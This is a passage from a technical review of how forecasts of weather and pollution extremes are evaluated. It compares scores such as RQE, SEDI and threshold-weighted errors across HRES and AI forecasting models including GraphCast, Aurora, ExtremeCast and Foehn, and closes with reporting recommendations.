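Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran several checks. In one, they used only cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still had the smaller errors. But requiring both models to forecast a record removes every false alarm that HRES raised alone. It also selects cases in which HRES supports GraphCast's forecast of a record. Outcomes in those cases will tend to be more extreme than GraphCast's forecast alone would imply, so GraphCast's forecasts could look too weak even if they were well calibrated.

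Their precision-recall curves are stronger evidence. Precision is the share of forecast records that happened, and recall is the hit rate. The researchers raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by a common multiple of their local standard deviation and recalculated both numbers each time. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for all three kinds of record. A difference in how often the models forecast records can't explain this, because the adjustment lets GraphCast forecast them more often. But the different references might explain it, since HRES has an advantage when the "truth" comes from its own system.

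The study also found that the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models cannot extrapolate beyond their training data and behave as if they had a soft upper limit. The growing error is weak evidence of a limit, because the damped forecast in the normal case has no such limit and its shortfall of 0.36y also grows in proportion to the outcome.

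Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap between HRES and the AI models at short lead times, which is harder to explain by damping because little uncertainty remains to average over. With a correlation of 0.98, the damped forecast's RMSE on the top 0.1% of outcomes is only 0.03 standard deviations larger than the stretched forecast's, compared with 0.40 at a correlation of 0.8. The AI models may be failing to extrapolate, the choice of reference may be producing the gap, or both. When Zhang and colleagues scored the operational AI models and HRES against the same fields, HRES still scored better, but those were HRES's own starting fields.

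### One set of records, several scores

Zhang and Lerch then joined a study designed to find out why the published rankings disagree. Biegert and colleagues, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, a newer AI model. They used 708 starting times in 2022 and the same definition of a record, and they scored all four models against the fields from which the forecasts started. Only the score changed:

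| Score | Cases that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | All | HRES slightly ahead at one day, AI models ahead later |
| Outcome-weighted squared error | Observed records only | HRES generally best, Pangu-Weather generally worst |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Hits, misses and false alarms | Aurora generally best, HRES worst at longer lead times |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | All, after recalibration | No consistent winner, Pangu-Weather generally worst |

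The outcome-weighted error reproduces the main finding of Zhang and colleagues, but a score that includes false alarms reverses that finding on the same forecasts and records.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a probability forecast with the outcome at every value the outcome could take. At each value, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below that value, subtracts 1 if it was and 0 if it was not, and squares the difference. The score is the total of these squares over all values, and lower is better. The threshold-weighted version includes only the values above a chosen threshold.

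Suppose again that the wind has a one-in-five chance of reaching 30 m/s and will otherwise reach 10 m/s, and set the threshold at 25 m/s. An honest forecast of a 20% chance scores 3.2 if the storm comes and 0.2 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.8. The expected score is 1.0 for a forecast of certain calm and 4.0 for a forecast of a certain storm. The forecast of a certain storm does worst because calm days now count towards the score.

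The "potential" version scores each model's forecasts after converting them into probability forecasts, so it measures only the information they contain. In *Towards Fair Comparisons*, with ERA5 as the reference, GraphCast beat HRES on this score for record highs and lows of every variable tested, at every lead time from one to ten days. In the 2022 comparison, which used ECMWF's fields as the reference, HRES did best at short lead times. The two studies also differ in year and grid, but their results suggest that the choice of reference matters most at short lead times.

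The potential score measures how well a forecaster could do with an ideally corrected model, because the method fits the correction to the same cases it scores. *Towards Fair Comparisons* also fitted a correction to 2018–2019 and tested it on HRES and Pangu-Weather forecasts for 2020. The ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The gap between the potential and the achieved score generally widened at more extreme thresholds, where there were fewer past cases for fitting the correction.

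### Misses, false alarms and a threefold penalty

The contingency table for heat records over land shows why the scores disagree. It combines all lead times:

| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES catches about half of the records, but nearly two in three of its record forecasts are false alarms. Aurora catches about a quarter, and most of its record forecasts are right. A score that ignores false alarms will therefore rank HRES higher. For heat, false alarms make up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted squared error, while misses make up 58% of Aurora's.

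The threshold-weighted squared error also penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. Take a record of 35 °C and two errors that mirror each other:

| | Forecast | Outcome | Ordinary squared error | Threshold-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 33 °C | 37 °C | 16 | 4 |
| False alarm | 37 °C | 33 °C | 16 | 12 |

The difference comes from how the weighted score divides up the squared error. The ordinary squared error adds up contributions from tiny steps between the outcome and the forecast, where each step contributes its length times twice its distance from the outcome. The weighted score keeps only the steps above 35 °C, which cover half the distance in both cases. Those steps lie 0 to 2 degrees from the outcome in the miss and contribute 4 in total, but they lie 2 to 4 degrees from it in the false alarm and contribute 12.

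If tomorrow's temperature will be either 33 or 37 °C and a forecaster must choose one, 37 °C gives the better expected score only if it is at least 75% likely. Few heat-warning services would wait for that much certainty. Biegert and colleagues caution against reading the factor of three as an economic cost. They say it arises because the score still rewards forecasts of the average outcome, which arguably favours AI models trained on squared error.

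HRES scores better than the AI models on the outcome-weighted error but worse on the threshold-weighted error. Since the forecasts from all four models contain similar information about records, HRES did badly on the threshold-weighted error mainly because of miscalibration, which grew sharply with lead time. "Miscalibration" here means departing from the average outcome, which HRES is not designed to forecast.

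### SEDI for the heat records

Biegert and colleagues do not report SEDI, but their table allows an illustration if one assumes a base rate of 0.1%. That is close to the one in 1,100 from the study of 2020. The hit rate is 1 minus the miss rate, and the false-alarm rate is

F = frequency bias × false-alarm ratio × p / (1 − p)

For HRES, this gives H = 0.53, F = 0.00099 and a SEDI of 0.85. GraphCast and Aurora both score 0.75, and Pangu-Weather scores 0.68. Halving or doubling the assumed base rate shifts these values by about 0.02 and leaves HRES clearly ahead.

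These are raw scores from forecasts with very different frequency biases, so they don't show which model places records best. A proper recalibration would need the forecasts themselves, but two simple models give an idea of its effect. The first is the textbook model with equal spread before events and non-events, and the second is the normal case, where forecast and outcome are jointly normal. Fitting each model to the table and moving the forecast threshold until the frequency bias is 1 gives:

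| Model | Raw SEDI | Recalibrated, equal-spread model | Recalibrated, jointly normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GraphCast | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Aurora | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

HRES's lead over GraphCast shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 under the first ROC model and 0.01 under the second. Its lead over Aurora nearly disappears under the first and reverses under the second. If the forecast models' ROC curves instead followed SEDI contours, recalibration would not change their SEDI, so the table alone is not enough to explain the raw gap. But together with the finding that all four models contain similar information, the table suggests that much of the gap reflects how often the models forecast records. Pangu-Weather stays last in every column, which fits its lower information content in the study.

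The results for the whole globe are consistent with this. With oceans and Antarctica included, HRES's frequency bias for heat records drops from 1.52 to 0.36. At the same assumed base rate, its raw SEDI is then about 0.65, the same as GraphCast's and Aurora's, while Pangu-Weather's is 0.60. Aurora also has a lower outcome-weighted error than HRES for heat records worldwide, so the earlier result depends on the region as well as the score. The comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency bias, because records at sea may be harder or easier to forecast than those on land.

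### What no average score can identify

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no score can settle how well a forecast captures many properties of the tail, where the most extreme events lie.

They start from the idea of an elicitable property. A property of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring function has an expected score that is lowest when the forecaster reports the property's true value, and only then. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and quantiles are elicitable too. The theorem concerns properties T that behave as follows when two distributions F₀ and F₁ are mixed in any proportion λ between 0 and 1 (a mixing share here, not the measure of extremal dependence):

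T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁))

Brehmer and Strokorb call such a property a max-functional. They prove that a max-functional is not elicitable on a class of distributions that contains all mixtures of its members, unless it has the same value for every member. The highest possible value is one example. If one climate has winds of up to 40 m/s and another up to 60 m/s, any mixture of the two has winds of up to 60 m/s.

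Suppose a suitable score existed. A report of 40 would have the better expected score in the first climate, and a report of 60 would have it in the second. Expected scores change linearly as the mixture shifts from one climate to the other, so at some mixture the two reports must have equal expected scores. But the true maximum of every mixture is 60, so the report of 60 should always have the better expected score, which is a contradiction.

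The coefficient η, which describes how quickly hits disappear as events get rarer, is also a max-functional for pairs of variables whose individual tails follow the same power law. The extremal dependence 2η − 1, which SEDI approaches for recalibrated forecasts, is therefore not elicitable either. This means that averaging a score over cases cannot reward forecasters for reporting the true η. It doesn't invalidate SEDI, which evaluators calculate from a whole contingency table.

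Some properties that are not elicitable alone are elicitable jointly with others. The variance, for example, can be computed from the mean and the mean square, which are both elicitable. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions on how the elicitable properties behave, no finite set of them is enough to compute a max-functional that is unbounded or takes every value in an open interval.

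The problem remains when forecasts are whole probability distributions. A proper scoring rule has its lowest expected score when the forecast matches the true distribution. For any such rule, mixing a small enough share of another distribution into a perfect forecast keeps the expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible, even if the other distribution has a completely different tail. Suppose the wind never exceeds 40 m/s, and an otherwise perfect forecast gives a 0.1% chance of 100 m/s. Its maximum is 60 m/s too high, but its expected CRPS is at most 0.0001 m/s worse. Weighting the score towards extremes doesn't remove this limitation.

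In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), Allen, Koh and colleagues extend the result by showing that a class of scoring rules is uninformative for comparing two forecasters who both have the wrong tail behaviour. They see no gain in using proper scoring rules for that purpose.

Both papers concern the limit of the tail, beyond any fixed threshold. The probability of a wind above 30 m/s and the 99.9th percentile are both elicitable, so evaluators can score forecasts of either fairly, as long as they also count days without a storm.

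## What the two measures show when used together

RQE measures how strong a forecast's extremes are, and recalibrated SEDI measures how well they match the observed ones in place and time. Three invented forecasts of the same daily wind show how to read the two together. The observations are normally distributed anomalies, and an event is an anomaly in the top 1%.

- The weak forecast is 80% of the observed anomaly every day.
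- The shuffled forecast contains the observed anomalies in random order.
- The rescaled forecast starts as the damped forecast from the normal case, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. Dividing it by 0.8 restores its full strength.

| Forecast | RQE (mean) | Frequency bias | Raw SEDI | Recalibrated SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −20% | 0.18 | Undefined (limit 1) | Undefined (limit 1) |
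| Shuffled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Damped, before rescaling | −20% | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Damped, after rescaling | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The weak forecast misses 82% of the events at the observed threshold but never gives a false alarm. SEDI approaches 1 as the false-alarm rate approaches zero, and a single false alarm in 100,000 days would lower the forecast's raw SEDI to 0.75. Raw SEDI can therefore be high for a forecast that misses most events, and only RQE or the frequency bias reveals the problem.

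With recalibrated SEDI, the combinations have a simple reading:

| | Recalibrated SEDI well above zero | Recalibrated SEDI near zero |
|---|---|---|
| **RQE near zero** | Right strength, well placed | Right strength, misplaced |
| **RQE clearly negative** | Too weak, but well placed | Too weak and misplaced |

The table applies when RQE is near zero at every level, not just on average. For SEDI, "well above zero" should mean above the score of a simple alternative such as persistence.

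The two damped rows of the first table show that a rise in raw SEDI after a model change is weak evidence of better detection if the model's extremes also became stronger.

### A training loss that penalises weak extremes

ExtremeCast, the AI model that Xu and colleagues presented in 2024, is the most informative case because they published both measures for six versions of it. They trained it with an asymmetric loss called Exloss, which is the squared error with extra weight on some cases:

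Exloss = Σ [S × (forecast − truth)]²

The factor S is 100/81 when the true value is in the top 10% and the forecast is too low, or when the true value is in the bottom 10% and the forecast is too high. Otherwise it is 1. Because the formula squares S, these errors get 1.52 times the usual weight. The paper's derivation instead applies 100/81 to the squared error, which gives a weight of 1.23.

In the earlier example, the wind has a one-in-five chance of reaching 30 m/s and is otherwise 10 m/s. A forecast of 14 m/s minimises the expected squared error. If only the storm counts as extreme, Exloss raises the best forecast to 14.7 m/s with the smaller weight and 15.5 m/s with the larger one, both still far below the storm's 30 m/s.

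Xu and colleagues justify the weight with extreme value theory. The highest of many values follows a skewed distribution, for which the likelihood penalises an overestimate more than an equally large underestimate. They choose the weight to balance these two penalties when errors are small. However, solving their equation numerically gives a weight of only about 1.03, so the weight they used is better seen as a design choice. Squared error also damps forecasts of normally distributed variables, so skewness isn't needed to explain why forecast extremes are too weak.

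ExtremeCast has two other components. One is a diffusion model, which adds fine detail to the surface forecasts. The other, ExBooster, needs no training and works on one map at a time:

1. Make 50 copies of the forecast map and add different random noise to each.
2. Pool all the values from the copies and sort them.
3. Split the sorted values into groups of 50, one group for each grid point on the map, and take the median of each group.
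4. Give the highest median to the grid point that had the highest original value, the next highest to the next, and so on.

The adjusted map has a wider range of values, but its grid points rank in the same order as before. ExBooster therefore strengthens the extremes without adding information about where they will occur.

These are the results for five-day forecasts with different combinations of components, scored against ERA5. The SEDI thresholds are local 99.5th percentiles:

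| Components | RQE, eastward wind | SEDI, wind speed | RQE, temperature | SEDI, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.120 | 0.430 | −0.0023 | 0.564 |
| Exloss | −0.079 | 0.516 | −0.0012 | 0.622 |
| Exloss, diffusion | −0.050 | 0.552 | +0.0002 | 0.693 |
| Exloss, ExBooster | −0.037 | 0.577 | −0.0007 | 0.641 |
| Diffusion, ExBooster | −0.030 | 0.578 | +0.0005 | 0.695 |
| All three | −0.012 | 0.606 | +0.0008 | 0.711 |

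For wind, the two measures rank the six versions in the same order. For temperature, SEDI rises steadily with RQE, even after RQE passes zero and the hottest values become slightly too hot. SEDI would be unlikely to track strength this closely if it measured only placement.

ExBooster provides the clearest test. Adding it to Exloss raises SEDI by 0.06 for wind and 0.02 for temperature, and adding it to Exloss and diffusion raises SEDI by about as much. A small part of this gain could come from changes in the order of forecast values, because the SEDI thresholds compare values at each location across dates, while ExBooster adjusts each map separately. ExBooster also adjusts the two components of wind separately, which can change the order of wind speeds. But it adds no new information about the weather, so nearly all of the gain must come from forecasts crossing the threshold more often.

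Exloss and the diffusion model might also improve placement, since both involve further training, but the published scores can't show whether they do. All three components together raise SEDI for wind by 0.18, and rescaling raised the invented forecast's SEDI by 0.15 without adding information. Recalibrated scores for the same six versions would separate the effect of better placement from that of rescaling.

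The same doubt applies to the comparison with other models. Xu and colleagues report that ExtremeCast has the highest SEDI for wind at every percentile they tested. For temperature at the 99.5th percentile, it leads only for the first 24 hours and is then about level with FuXi-Extreme and the IFS. They also compare three-day forecasts of a heatwave in southeastern China in August 2022. ExtremeCast's highest temperature for the region was 37.01 °C, close to ERA5's 37.25 °C. This comparison also tests strength, because a regional maximum doesn't depend on where in the region it occurs.

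### Adding detail with a diffusion model

FuXi-Extreme (2023) used a diffusion model alone to correct weak extremes. Developers train such a model to recover real weather maps after adding random noise to them. To produce a forecast, the model gradually turns noise into a detailed map, guided here by a smooth forecast from the older model FuXi. FuXi-Extreme refines five surface variables, including temperature, wind and rain, for forecasts of up to five days.

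*FuXi-Extreme* reports that, in tests on 2018 data, the original FuXi had a higher SEDI than HRES at the 90th and 95th percentiles, about the same SEDI at the 98th, and a lower one at the 99.5th. The FuXi-Extreme model had the highest scores overall. Damping alone could explain the original FuXi's decline, so it may locate the most extreme weather as well as HRES does but make it too weak. The paper does not give the RQE or frequency bias for each percentile, which would have helped readers judge this.

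Its results for 29 forecasts of five tropical cyclones come closer to separating strength from placement. Adding the diffusion model reduced the error in maximum wind speed but hardly changed the error in the cyclone's position, which was slightly larger with the diffusion model for the first two days. This fits the view that the diffusion model mainly adds strength. The test of placement is limited, though, because the tracking method relies partly on winds higher in the atmosphere, which are identical in FuXi and FuXi-Extreme.

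The cyclone results also show how much the ranking of forecasts on storm strength depends on the reference data. HRES had the smallest errors in both wind speed and central pressure when compared with IBTrACS, a worldwide collection of cyclone records. However, FuXi and FuXi-Extreme both had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, in which the cyclones are weaker.

### Air pollution: quartiles, members and means

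Forecasts of smog and dust storms also tend to underestimate peaks. SynCast, the model in *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (2025), uses an adapted version of Pangu-Weather to forecast particulate pollution in the Middle East and North Africa, and a diffusion model to refine the forecasts. In one-day forecasts of PM2.5 (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across), the diffusion model changed RQE from −0.0024 to −0.0019 and raised SEDI at the 90th percentile from 0.698 to 0.716.

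The paper describes the change in RQE as a 20.8% reduction, but the error fell only from 0.24% to 0.19%. It is also unclear which percentiles this error covers, because the main text gives the range as the 90th to 99.99th, while the formula in the appendix averages the errors at the 25th, 50th and 75th. Under that formula, a forecaster could lower every value above the 75th percentile to that percentile and still get a perfect score of zero, even though the forecast would contain no severe pollution.

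If the numbers do refer to high percentiles, the model was almost unbiased before the diffusion step. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's example of a May 2022 dust storm, where the unrefined forecast clearly underestimated the peaks. Either way, RQE gives little support for the claim that SynCast improves forecasts of extremes.

The rise in SEDI is small, and higher forecast values could explain it. SynCast uses the diffusion model's output only where the initial forecast already exceeds the local climatology by a set margin, so it can strengthen a dust plume that the initial forecast made too weak but can't add one that the initial forecast missed.

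The diffusion step also reduced the root-mean-square error for PM2.5 by about 1%, but it may have done so without adding information. Rescaling a damped forecast normally increases that error, but SynCast's developers trained the initial model on the logarithm of pollution, with a loss that penalizes large errors less than squared error does. For a variable with a few very high values, such training tends to produce forecasts below the mean, so raising the high values could reduce the error even without better placement.

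*Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale* (Kheder, Boy and Liu, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, an AI model called Foehn. Foehn computes where the air arriving at each place has come from and produces an ensemble of daily PM2.5 maps for up to seven days ahead. It learns from estimates on a 1 km grid, which combine satellite data, weather reanalyses and station measurements. The paper mainly compares Foehn with the operational forecast of Europe's Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), whose grid cells are about 40 km wide.

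Kheder and colleagues define an extreme day as one above the local 99th percentile. In tests on 2022 data, the mean of Foehn's ensemble detected such days four days ahead as well as the CAMS forecast did one day ahead. The result also held at monitoring stations when the researchers kept the same thresholds, but it did not hold beyond one day when they used each station's own percentiles.

That difference suggests some of Foehn's advantage depends on the thresholds. The CAMS forecast is biased low relative to the 1 km estimates, so it would too rarely reach a threshold taken from those estimates, even on days when it correctly predicted unusually dirty air. Setting a separate threshold for each forecast would remove this disadvantage.

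Each member of a Foehn ensemble is a sharp map with realistic peaks, but the ensemble mean is smoother and can miss the peak of an episode several days ahead. Calculating RQE from single members and SEDI from the mean could therefore give a near-zero RQE and a high SEDI, even though no single forecast would have both.

As with the cyclones, the reference data can hide a forecast's low bias. At stations in India, the 1 km estimates average 5.9 µg/m³ below the measurements, and Foehn's forecasts average 10.9 µg/m³ below the measurements. Scoring Foehn against the estimates would hide more than half of its shortfall.

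### Heavy rain: counting the warnings

The rainfall study by Najafi and colleagues uses SEDI as its main score for extremes. The earlier estimate of false alarms showed that the study's highest output, the 99.9th percentile, gets much of its high SEDI from frequent warnings. The same estimate, applied to the study's other outputs, shows a more convincing improvement.

The researchers generated 83 artificial days of extreme rain and added them to the training data for Florida. These are the results at 200 mm per day, with 2,111 observed events. The middle three columns are estimates from the published SEDI values, assuming that SEDI covers all land cells and days:

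| Output | Hits | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right | Frequency bias | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model (single value) | 88 | 140 | 39% | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Median | 14 | 80 | 14% | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Median, with artificial days | 1,038 | 1,200 | 47% | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1,598 | 17,500 | 8% | 9 | 0.93 |

With the artificial days, the median's hits rise from 14 to 1,038, and a larger share of its warnings are correct. Lowering a warning threshold usually reduces that share, so more frequent warnings are unlikely to explain the improvement. The median's frequency bias also happens to be close to 1, so its score of 0.87 is nearly a recalibrated one. That score is better evidence of skill in placing heavy rain than the 99.9th percentile's 0.93.

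The improvement may not carry over to other places. In California, a similar set of artificial days lowered the median's SEDI at 200 mm from 0.83 to 0.74. The Florida figures also come from one training run. Najafi and colleagues found that adding more than about 1% artificial days in Florida made the results worse.

Some of the study's other SEDI values come from tables with empty cells. At 300 mm per day in California, the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentile outputs each detect all 15 events, and the paper gives each a SEDI of 1.000, although the formula is undefined without misses. The equal scores also do not reflect a difference in false alarms. The model's design makes the 99.9th percentile higher than the other two everywhere, so it must give at least as many false alarms as they do. Outputs with no hits get a SEDI of 0.000 in one table and −0.210 in a separate experiment.

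*PARDIG* (2026) evaluates satellite-based rainfall estimates with a fuller set of measures, including SEDI, frequency bias, the hit rate and the share of predicted events that happened. Frequency bias at a series of fixed rain rates gives much the same information as RQE at a series of percentiles, so this set covers both the strength and the placement of rainfall.

The paper's headline measure is the CSI, measured here against radar in the United States:

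| Rain rate | PARDIG | MSWEP | IMERG Final | ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per hour | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 4 mm per hour | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 25 mm per hour | 0.12 | 0.03 or less | 0.03 or less | 0.03 or less |

MSWEP combines satellite, reanalysis and rain-gauge data. PARDIG's CSI falls by three-quarters between the lightest and heaviest rates in the table, but much of this is the usual decline for rarer events. If its frequency bias were 1 throughout, and the base rate were 3% at 1 mm per hour and 0.01% at 25 mm per hour, SEDI would fall only from about 0.85 to 0.73.

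The gap between PARDIG and the other products at 25 mm per hour reflects differences in both the intensity and the location of the rain they produce. ERA5, MSWEP and IMERG Final all produce rain of 15 mm per hour or more too rarely, so using lower thresholds for them might recover some of the events they miss. PARDIG also places rain more accurately, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Its skill held up in 2024 and 2025, which were not in its training data. Its CSI at 15 mm per hour in the United States was 0.24–0.25 in those years, compared with an average of 0.21 for 2016–2023.

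### What to report

For readers to interpret RQE and SEDI, a study needs to state:

- **How it calculated RQE.** This includes the percentile levels, whether the result is a sum or a mean, whether the quantiles come from single maps or pooled ones, and the baseline for any anomalies. The study should also plot the error at each percentile.
- **Which forecast it scored.** A single run, an ensemble member, an ensemble mean and a 99.9th percentile can have very different extremes, so both measures should use the same one.
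- **What it used as the truth.** The study should say whether the model trained on the same dataset and, where possible, add scores against station measurements or cyclone records.
- **How it defined an event.** The study should say whether the threshold is a fixed amount or a local percentile, which data and years it comes from, and how common the event is.
- **SEDI before and after recalibration, with the original frequency bias.**
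- **The four counts in each contingency table.** From these, readers can check the formula and calculate the hit rate, false-alarm ratio and any other score they prefer. If a cell is empty, the study should say so and explain how it obtained a SEDI.
- **How uncertain the scores are.** The study should give an interval from block resampling and the number of separate storms or pollution episodes.
- **How a simple forecast scores on the same events.** A SEDI of 0.6 means more if readers know that persistence gets 0.3 than if they have only zero to compare it with.
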